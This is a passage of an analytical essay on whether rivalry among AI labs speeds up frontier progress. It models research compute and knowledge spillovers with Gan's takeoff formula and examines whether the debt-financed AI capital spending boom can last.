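Only the spillovers directly affect how fast the frontier advances. If OpenAI's research takes customers from Anthropic, the research still exists, though Anthropic may have less money for its own. The study therefore gives some support to the mobilization view, because it suggests that competing firms' research adds up to more than each firm can use alone. But a patent makes an invention public, while an AI lab can keep a training method secret, so spillovers between labs could be smaller than those the study found.

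### Gan's takeoff model

Gan's model follows a lab from automated machine learning engineering to superhuman science, while the lab's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab uses half of it for research on more capable models and 5 percent for safety research, and serves customers with the rest. Its capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 at the rate

*φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*

where *K* is the lab's compute, *x* is the share it uses for capability research, and *φ*(*F*) is how productive research is when models have reached capability *F*. This is much like the formula of Jones and Williams, with *ε*, which Gan sets to one half, in the place of *λ*.

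Better models and growing compute both speed up research, so a lab at full speed takes about 15 of its 18 months to get halfway.

The time to finish follows in two steps. Getting from 0 to 1 takes a fixed amount of research, after allowing for the help from better models. The lab's capacity for research doubles every year, half as fast as its compute grows, because of the square root. If a lab has *c* times as much research compute as in the 18-month case, it therefore finishes after *T* months, where

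2^(*T*/12) = 1 + 1.83/√*c*

Setting *c* to 1 gives 18 months, and setting it to one half gives Gan's 22.1 months for a lab that halves its research.

Because compute keeps growing, a one-time increase can save only the time that growth would have taken to provide it. If compute doubles every six months, having 50 percent more saves at most three and a half months.

Gan took the 18-month figure from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The scenario is also set in a period when AI can already automate much of its own development, so the numbers apply only loosely to earlier years.

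### One developer or three labs

Gan's formula can also be used to compare one large lab with several smaller ones, although Gan doesn't use it that way. The following calculation illustrates the comparison with invented amounts of compute.

The compute that rivalry adds can speed up the frontier or slow it down, depending on how much the labs share. Suppose a single developer would take 18 months to reach a given capability, and rivalry raises total research compute by half but divides it equally among three labs. If the labs share every finding at once, they work like one lab with 1.5 times the single developer's compute and finish in about 15.8 months, roughly two months sooner. If they share nothing, each lab has half the single developer's compute and takes about 22.1 months, roughly four months longer.

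| Three labs' total research compute, relative to a single developer | Full sharing | No sharing |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 18.0 months | 24.7 months |
| 1.5 times | 15.8 months | 22.1 months |
| 2 times | 14.4 months | 20.3 months |
| 3 times | 12.5 months | 18.0 months |

If three equal labs share no knowledge, they need three times a single developer's compute in total for each to match it. With the December 2025 shares, the five labs together would need about 3.5 times as much for OpenAI, which had 28 percent of their total, to match the single developer. Few people would claim that rivalry has multiplied compute by that much, and it may have added hardly any compared with what a threatened leader would have used. So if labs learned nothing from each other, the race would probably be slowing AI down.

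This penalty is in addition to any effect of how labs use their chips. The fixed-pool model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gave the opposite result because firms with rivals moved resources from safety to speed, whereas here every lab uses the same share of its compute for research.

The result doesn't depend much on the exponent of one half. If the pace rose in proportion to research compute, the labs with 1.5 times the compute would take 15.0 months with full sharing and 23.4 with none. With an exponent of one quarter, they would take 16.6 and 20.6. The labs that share nothing need three times the compute in each case.

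The assumption that compute grows equally fast with and without rivals is more doubtful. A single developer under less pressure might start with the same chips but add to them more slowly. If its compute doubled every nine months instead of every six, it would have half the rivals' total after 18 months and would take 20.7 months to finish. Three labs that started with the same total compute as the single developer and shared all their work would finish in 18 months, so faster growth in compute would have saved 2.7 months. As with a one-time increase, the benefit would vanish if the labs kept enough of their work to themselves.

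### How fast findings spread

Real labs fall somewhere between sharing everything and sharing nothing, and some findings may never leak. In the case with 1.5 times the compute, each of the three labs has half the single developer's compute, so its two rivals together have as much as the single developer. If a lab can use half of what its rivals' research produces, it has in effect the same compute as the single developer and takes the same 18 months.

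Findings can also leak late. Suppose every finding reaches rivals eventually, and no lab repeats another's work in the meantime. A lab then has its own results at once and the others' some months later. By Gan's formula with this change, the three labs take the following times, where a single developer would take 18 months:

| Delay before rivals can use a finding | Total research compute up by half | Total research compute doubled |
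|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 months | 14.4 months |
| 3 months | 17.0 months | 15.6 months |
| 6 months | 18.1 months | 16.7 months |
| 12 months | 19.9 months | 18.5 months |
| Findings never leak | 22.1 months | 20.3 months |

If rivalry increases compute by 50%, it speeds up the frontier only if findings spread in less than about six months. If it doubles compute, findings can take up to about ten months to spread and the frontier will still move faster.

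In the best-known case of a competitor catching up, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, a Lawfare article, that OpenAI said little about its methods. Competitors learned from the release alone that the approach worked, so they could concentrate on reproducing it.

Catching up took longer in other cases. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in October 2026 matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

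These delays are close to the break-even points, so it matters exactly what they measure. They start when a lab releases a model, but the lab made the underlying discovery earlier, and researchers at a rival lab may see no hint of it until after months of testing. On the other hand, most of the imitators had far less compute than the leaders, and Anthropic could probably copy an OpenAI method faster than a university could.

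#### Routes between labs

Findings spread most easily when a lab publishes them. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Findings also spread through rumors and through researchers who change employers.

Labs also distill one another's models. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute needed for a given level of performance several times over, but probably not tenfold, though the evidence is patchy. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 62 percent on a set of difficult science questions and a 7-billion-parameter version scored 49 percent, compared with 72 percent for R1 itself.

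Distillation helps labs that trail the frontier much more than it advances the frontier. It can bring a follower close to the leader's last model, but it gives the leader nothing new. It speeds up the frontier mainly if the follower uses the compute it saves to find something the leader hasn't.

Even a lab that learns a rival's method immediately needs time to use it. Epoch AI notes that the lab would have to launch a new training run, which might take three months. The leaders keep improving in the meantime.

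If imitation were very effective, followers could skip most experiments and spend their compute on final training runs. If a leader spent $90 on experiments for every $10 on the final run, a follower that knew everything the leader had learned could match the model for $10, and one that knew half of it would need $55. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern and found that MiniMax spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does, as expected, but Z.ai spends about the same share as OpenAI. Most of the difference between MiniMax and OpenAI disappears when MiniMax's video models are excluded. So followers still run a lot of experiments, either because they can't find out what the leaders know or because they are testing ideas of their own.

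Competition also makes labs more secretive, because publishing does a lab little harm unless it has rivals. Labs in a close race have good reason to hide what they know and to block distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic are now doing more effectively. The rivalry that attracts the most money may therefore also slow the spread of findings the most.

The same delay in copying a rival's method should matter more as progress speeds up. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the capability range takes only three months at full speed, so rivals who copied a method four months late would get it after the leader had finished. But AI could also shorten the delay, if models become good at working out how a rival built something.

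Findings probably take six months to a year to get from one lab's first successful experiment to regular use at another, though this is a guess from a handful of cases. If that range is right, 50% more compute would leave the frontier moving at about the same speed or somewhat slower, while doubling compute would probably speed it up modestly.

### When parallel work isn't duplication

The calculations so far treat three labs as equivalent, at best, to one lab of their combined size. The three labs could make more progress than that if they have different ideas.

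Suppose an approach to a research problem has a 30 percent chance of working within a year. If three labs all try it, and it works either for all of them or for none, the chance of success is still 30 percent. If they instead try three unrelated approaches with the same odds, the chance that at least one works is 66 percent.

A single developer could also try three approaches, so rivalry helps only if the single developer would have tried fewer. It might have, because one group of managers decides what it works on, and they can all be wrong about the same thing. Google invented the transformer, but OpenAI did more to turn it into a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

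Labs with little compute may also take risks that leaders avoid. Epoch AI argues that a shortage of chips pushes them to try ideas that are unlikely to work but could save a lot of compute. A failed experiment wastes more compute when the training run is many times larger, so leaders may prefer methods they know. But most of the biggest advances, including the transformer and reasoning models, came from labs with plenty of compute, which suggests that a large research budget doesn't stop a lab from taking risks.

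The speedup also depends on why returns to compute diminish. Gan applies the square root to each lab's compute. If returns diminish because the whole field is running out of good experiments, three labs that share everything should do no better than one lab with all their chips, which is the assumption behind the 15.8 months. But returns might diminish because a single organization can pursue only so many good ideas at once. Then, as in Loury's patent race, three labs with different ideas would get more out of the same chips than one large lab. If their contributions added up and they shared them immediately, the three labs with 1.5 times the compute would finish in about 10.8 months.

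This seems too optimistic, because the labs' ideas overlap heavily. Within months of o1's release, several labs turned to reasoning models. They learned from OpenAI's success, but they also used compute to solve a problem OpenAI had already solved.

Even if separate labs share nothing, luck can also speed up the frontier, because it advances as soon as the first lab succeeds. Suppose three such labs would each take 22.1 months on average, with a standard deviation of four months due to luck. If their luck is unrelated, the first finishes after about 18.7 months on average, nearly as soon as the single developer. Having three labs helps much less if they are all stuck on the same problem or waiting for the same chips.

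Parallel work is therefore probably worth more than the no-sharing case implies. It is hard to say how much more, because nobody outside the labs knows how similar their experiments are.

### What the labs could measure

An auditor with access to several labs' records could answer much of this by comparing when each lab first got a few dozen methods to work, without publishing what the methods are. The auditor would also have to record whether the later lab copied the method or discovered it independently. The two look the same from outside, but copying can save a lab months of experiments it would otherwise have to run.

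The same auditor could take a random sample of one lab's experiments and check how many a rival had already run. An overlap of 10 percent would suggest that the labs were mostly exploring different things, while 60 percent would suggest that much of the extra compute was being wasted. Failed experiments deserve particular attention, because rivals may learn what worked from a released model but rarely learn what didn't.

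Researchers would also need to know how strongly pace responds to compute inside a single lab. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. With Gan's exponent, this should have doubled its pace each year, assuming the share of compute going to research and everything else stayed the same. But that share was higher in 2024 than in 2025, and better tools probably helped, so researchers can't confirm the exponent from total compute alone. A lab could test it more directly by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and counting the useful improvements each team finds.

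A merger between two labs would help check all of these measurements. If the labs combined their research and chips and then improved their models much faster than either had before, they had probably been repeating or hiding a lot of useful work. If they improved no faster than the better lab had alone, the other lab's research had added little that the better one could use. And if the merged lab found new methods more slowly than the two had separately, competition had helped progress more than duplication had hurt it.

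## Whether the spending can last

If rivalry advances frontier AI by only a few months, a later collapse in investment could erase that gain. Companies that build too much during a race may spend the following years paying off debt, while a single developer with a steadier budget would have kept buying better chips. In that case, rivalry brings spending forward without adding much to the total.

### How the boom could unwind

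AI companies have to commit money early, because data centers and power connections take years to finish. Shortages push them to commit even earlier. The BIS warns in its annual report that companies are signing long contracts to secure scarce capacity, which will hurt them more if demand is lower than expected.

Many companies also borrow, and their debts don't shrink when revenue does. Suppose a small cloud company buys $10 billion of chips, using $8 billion borrowed at 9 percent interest and repaid over four years. Its loan payments are about $2.5 billion a year, and it spends another $600 million on electricity and staff. If it rents out the chips for $3.5 billion a year, it can cover these expenses. If rents fall by 30 percent, it is about $600 million short each year.

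If a cloud company can't repay loans secured by its AI chips, its lenders can seize the chips and sell them. But AI chips have few other uses, and the most likely buyers are other cloud companies with the same problem. The sale pushes down the price of chips, so other lenders' collateral loses value. Those lenders may then stop lending even to companies that could have repaid them.

Customers don't have to give up on AI for this to happen. Sales only have to grow more slowly than borrowers promised.

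Hyperscalers could also start a slump by cutting their own budgets. Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* describes how engineering firms and data center developers would then struggle to repay what they borrowed to expand. Private credit funds would be hit next, and some have already had to sell assets to repay investors who wanted their money back. In Lichtenberg (2026), *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*, the BIS official Zhang Tao expects a correction to unfold faster than past banking crises because so much of the money comes from lightly regulated funds.

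### What the companies owe

By Fitzgerald's count, the four largest hyperscalers had $62 billion of free cash flow over the year to the third quarter of 2026, down 70 percent from $209 billion a year earlier. The figure was $151 billion one quarter before, and another $89 billion drop would put it below zero. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion on capex in 2027. They would need over $200 billion in outside funding for that unless their operations bring in more cash than they do now.

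*The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) reports from company filings that Amazon's operations brought in $42.4 billion in cash in the third quarter, while it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment. Alphabet's free cash flow that quarter was −$9.1 billion, after it paid a $5.2 billion European fine, but it made a profit of $26.2 billion. Profit can exceed free cash flow by this much because a server's full cost is subtracted from free cash flow when the company pays for it, but from profit over six years.

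Alphabet raised much more than it needed to cover its negative free cash flow. It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the quarter, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. It will need the money soon, because its plan for the year implies $63–73 billion of capital spending in the fourth quarter.

Alphabet's quarterly filing also lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments and $130.5 billion of leases that haven't started, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Together these equal about five years of capex at this year's rate, though they also cover things like electricity and video rights. These contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely but also make a slump more expensive for Alphabet, because it has to keep paying its suppliers even if demand weakens.

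Alphabet has another $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment. It may have to pay if the tenants of those data centers can't. That is most likely when demand for AI is weak, and Alphabet's own cloud business would also be earning less then.

Seven large technology companies have obligations of more than $3 trillion, according to a Federal Reserve report that Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*. Over $1 trillion is for leases that haven't started, and the rest is for purchase contracts and guarantees. The total isn't comparable with debt because it includes payments that are many years away, without discounting them, and guarantees that cost nothing unless someone else fails to pay.

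Ordinary borrowing has grown quickly too. Companies issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing in 2026 up to October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. Such debt now makes up 31 percent of new investment-grade bonds from non-financial companies, up from less than 6 percent.

The strongest companies can still borrow easily, but they pay more than they used to. On bonds due in 2046, Microsoft pays 6.15 percent, Meta 7.35 percent and Oracle 8.65 percent. Moltzen counts only $9.5 billion of debt coming due at Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon in the first half of 2027, so a slump would threaten new construction well before it threatened these companies' survival.

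Smaller companies are in a much weaker position, and investors evidently think one of them, the neocloud CoreWeave, could fail. Insuring $10 million of its debt against default for five years costs about $4.8 million in total, compared with $1.5 million for Oracle and less than $700,000 for Nvidia.

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private credit funds hold much of the riskier debt. According to the BIS, funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15 percent of their portfolios. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, utilities and the funds that lend to them. Outsiders cannot easily tell who would bear the losses, and the BIS warns that some borrowers may have pledged the same asset more than once.

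### When suppliers pay their customers

Circular financing, in which a supplier invests in its own customer, can make a slump worse. Suppose a chip maker invests $5 billion in a cloud company, which then orders $5 billion of chips a year. If the cloud company goes bankrupt, the chip maker loses both its investment and its future orders. Its shares fall, and it has less money to support its other customers.

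Around 2001, telecom equipment makers lost money they had lent to their customers. Lucent had offered its customers $8.1 billion of financing, equal to 24 percent of its revenue, and eventually wrote off $3.5 billion of customer loans, according to Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*. Forty-seven local telephone carriers went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003.

In autumn 2025 Kshirsagar put Nvidia's investments and financing commitments at $110 billion, or 67 percent of its revenue. The comparison with Lucent makes Nvidia look worse than it was, because most of the $110 billion was a single promise to invest in OpenAI that Nvidia had not yet paid. Nvidia also mostly buys shares in its customers instead of lending to them. It can still lose everything it invests, but a customer that can't pay dividends doesn't default.

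Some circular deals appear in company accounts. Alphabet's $567.7 billion backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. The contract is only 3 percent of the backlog, but Google also owns part of Anthropic, a much larger customer.

These deals do little harm if people outside the AI industry eventually pay for the computing. A cloud supplier's stake in a lab matters little if the lab can pay its cloud bills from sales. The danger is greatest for labs and neoclouds that need new investment to pay for computing they have already ordered.

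### The BIS scenarios

In June 2026, the BIS estimated the AI sector's net surplus, meaning revenue minus capex and debt payments, for cumulative capex commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. It used the contest model behind the working paper's estimate of over-investment.

In the "AI delivers" scenario, companies get all the revenue they expect. In the "AI disappoints" scenario, productivity is half as high and investors withdraw part of the financing. The sector's surplus shrinks as competition drives up capital spending, and it can turn negative if AI disappoints.

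The same percentage shortfall in revenue does much more damage after a race has pushed up spending. Suppose $2 trillion of capex would bring in $4 trillion of revenue, and $4 trillion of capex would bring in $5 trillion. Leaving debt aside, the surplus would be $2 trillion in the first case and $1 trillion in the second. If revenue turned out to be half as large, the sector would break even in the first case and lose $1.5 trillion in the second.

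Spending has risen quickly since the BIS made its estimates. If the four largest hyperscalers reach $1 trillion a year in 2027 and stay there, they will have spent over $5 trillion between 2025 and 2030, which is more than the BIS considered. Some of that is not for AI, but the total also leaves out what other companies are spending to build.

The halved productivity is an assumption, so the scenarios can't show how likely a bust is. They also don't show whether one would have been avoided with only a single developer. A single developer would have faced the same disappointing sales, though probably with fewer data centers and less debt.

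### Railways and fiber-optic cable

The BIS names the British railway boom of the 1840s and the dot-com boom of the late 1990s as precedents. Many companies competed in each, and both booms left behind things that people kept using.

| | British railways, 1840s | American telecoms, late 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Hundreds of companies, with 263 railway acts in 1846 alone | About a dozen national fiber networks and hundreds of local carriers |
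| Spending | About 7 percent of national income at the peak in 1847 | Over $500 billion in five years, including switches and wireless networks, and about 1.2 percent of GDP at the peak in 2000 |
| Fall | Share prices fell by about two thirds from 1845 to 1850, and construction spending by more than half after 1847 | Capital spending fell by about half from 2000 to 2003 |
| What remained | About 6,000 miles of railway by 1850, up from 2,000 in 1843 | Cable that carriers could use for decades |

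Railway investors did badly, but passenger journeys more than quadrupled between 1850 and 1870. Competition also led companies to build many duplicate lines between the same towns. The economic historian Mark Casson has estimated that a well-planned network of about 13,000 miles could have served Britain as well as the 20,000 miles it had by 1914.

Telecom companies built fiber networks partly because they believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. By common estimates, less than a tenth of the fiber was in use in 2002. Even with traffic doubling annually, carriers had enough fiber to last more than three years, so the collapse in spending did little to slow the internet's growth.

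Spare AI chips would run out much sooner. Suppose a bust left half the world's AI chips idle. If demand for computing kept growing 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have, customers would be using all of them again within about nine months. If demand grew more slowly, the surplus would last longer, but the chips would be older by the time anyone needed them.

### What would still work after a bust

Critics of the comparison with fiber argue that AI chips will be nearly worthless by the end of a bust. Kshirsagar puts their useful life at one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five or six. A failed telecom company's cables could serve a new owner for decades, but three-year-old chips might not help a newcomer compete with companies that have the latest ones.

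The evidence for such a short chip life isn't strong. Part of it is an unnamed Google engineer's estimate that heavily used chips survive one to two years, or three at most. The other part is that Nvidia's newer GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100. But Anthropic agreed this year to pay billions of dollars for Colossus 1, a data center xAI opened in 2024, so two-year-old chips can still be very valuable during a shortage.

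A chip can also remain useful after it has stopped being a good investment. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about 11 cents an hour. If rents fell to 50 cents an hour, the chip would take almost nine years to earn back a price of $30,000. An owner with large debts might go bankrupt, but the next owner would still make money by renting the chip out.

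Companies are most likely to throw away old chips when power is scarce, because newer chips get more computing from the same grid connection. After a bust, power and buildings would be easier to find, so companies would have less reason to throw old chips away.

Most of the chips would also be fairly new. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold each year and chips last three years, about 64 percent of the world's working AI compute is less than a year old. Even if companies stopped buying chips altogether, only about 10 percent of the total would wear out in the first year, followed by 26 percent in the second and the remaining 64 percent in the third.

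Buildings and power equipment last much longer than servers, but they are the smaller part of the spending. A company that divides $100 as Alphabet does spends $65 on servers and $35 on buildings that last 20 years. If the servers last three years, then after five years the company has no working servers and about $26 worth of buildings. If the servers last six years, it has about $37 worth of servers and buildings combined.

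The buildings may be worth more to frontier AI developers than this suggests, because grid connections and transformers take so long to get. A company that bought a half-empty data center after a bust could fill it with new chips in months. The factories that chip and memory makers built during the boom would also remain, and their owners would probably cut prices to keep them busy. If hardware spending fell by 40 percent and prices by 30 percent, companies would buy only 14 percent less hardware.

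AI models and research methods don't wear out. A lab that discovers a better training method in 2026 can still use it in 2030, even if it has half as many chips by then.

### When a bust undoes the gain

A boom followed by a bust brings a capability forward if companies reach it before the drop in spending cancels out the earlier increase. Suppose a steady developer buys $400 billion of chips every year, while rivals together buy $700 billion a year for three years, $100 billion a year for the next three, and $400 billion a year after that. The rivals' total spending is higher until the end of the sixth year, when both totals reach $2.4 trillion.

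Suppose also that a dollar buys 40 percent more computing power each year, close to the recent rate. To keep the example simple, both start with no chips, use every chip they buy for research without duplication, and reach each capability after a fixed amount of computing.

| When the steady developer reaches a capability | Rivals, if chips last three years | Rivals, if chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
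| After 3 years | 9 months sooner | 9 months sooner |
| After 4 years | 11 months sooner | 10 months sooner |
| After 5 years | 7 months sooner | 7 months sooner |
| After 6 years | 8 months later | About the same time |
| After 7 years | 8 months later | 3 months later |

Rivals are well ahead of the steady developer for the first five years, including the first two of the bust. They then fall behind because the steady developer buys most of its computing power later, when chips are better. If chips last three years, the rivals have only a quarter as much computing power in the sixth year.

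Longer-lasting chips make little difference to the early gains but reduce the later delay. A boom is therefore most likely to speed up capabilities that are already close. If AI can take over much of its own development within a few years, rivals might also keep part of their lead through the bust, because better models would help them get more research out of fewer chips.

This delay would not occur if rivals' spending stayed above $400 billion, so the risk again depends on which single developer the rivals are compared with. Suppose rivals spend $600 billion a year and then cut that in half, as telecom companies did after 2000. They would then spend $300 billion, which is still more than a secure monopolist's $250 billion but much less than a threatened leader's $550 billion.

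The single developer might also cut its budget if customers wanted less AI than expected, since it would have less reason to build even with no rivals and no debt. In that case, rivalry would have caused only part of the fall in spending.

### Why this boom may be sturdier

People who expect the spending to last can point to real customers. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year. Cloud companies are short of capacity, whereas telecom companies had far more fiber than they could use. Amazon's Andy Jassy told investors, "We can fund this plan."

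The hyperscalers' profits also set them apart from the telecom companies, which financed most of their expansion with debt. Strong cash flow reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow at least until this year, according to the Federal Reserve's report, as cited by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. In the third quarter, however, three of the four had negative free cash flow.

Long-term debt gives Meta and Alphabet some protection. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI's debt bill* that Meta has sold bonds that run to 2065 and Alphabet has sold a 100-year note. Meta will have replaced its servers six or seven times before the last of its bonds comes due. Borrowing for so much longer than the servers last looks imprudent, but it also means Meta won't have to refinance those bonds in the middle of a slump.

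Shareholders are already uneasy. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64 percent the day after it reported its third-quarter results, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). The fall has made it more expensive for the company to raise money by selling stock, but Alphabet still expects to increase its capital spending significantly in 2027.

Labs have less to fall back on. With the money from its stock market listing, Anthropic may have around $200 billion in cash, a quarter to a third of what it has promised to pay for compute. The rest has to come from future sales or new investors. Anthropic could probably survive a bad year, but a long slump in sales would be much harder because it cannot cancel 70 percent of its contracts.

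The first companies to fail would probably be neoclouds and data center developers with a lot of debt. Labs with cash could then rent or buy their chips cheaply. Since the leading labs use less than half of the world's AI compute, they could keep growing for a while as the rest of the industry shrank. Capex could fall a long way before frontier AI development slowed, as long as investors and customers kept paying the labs.
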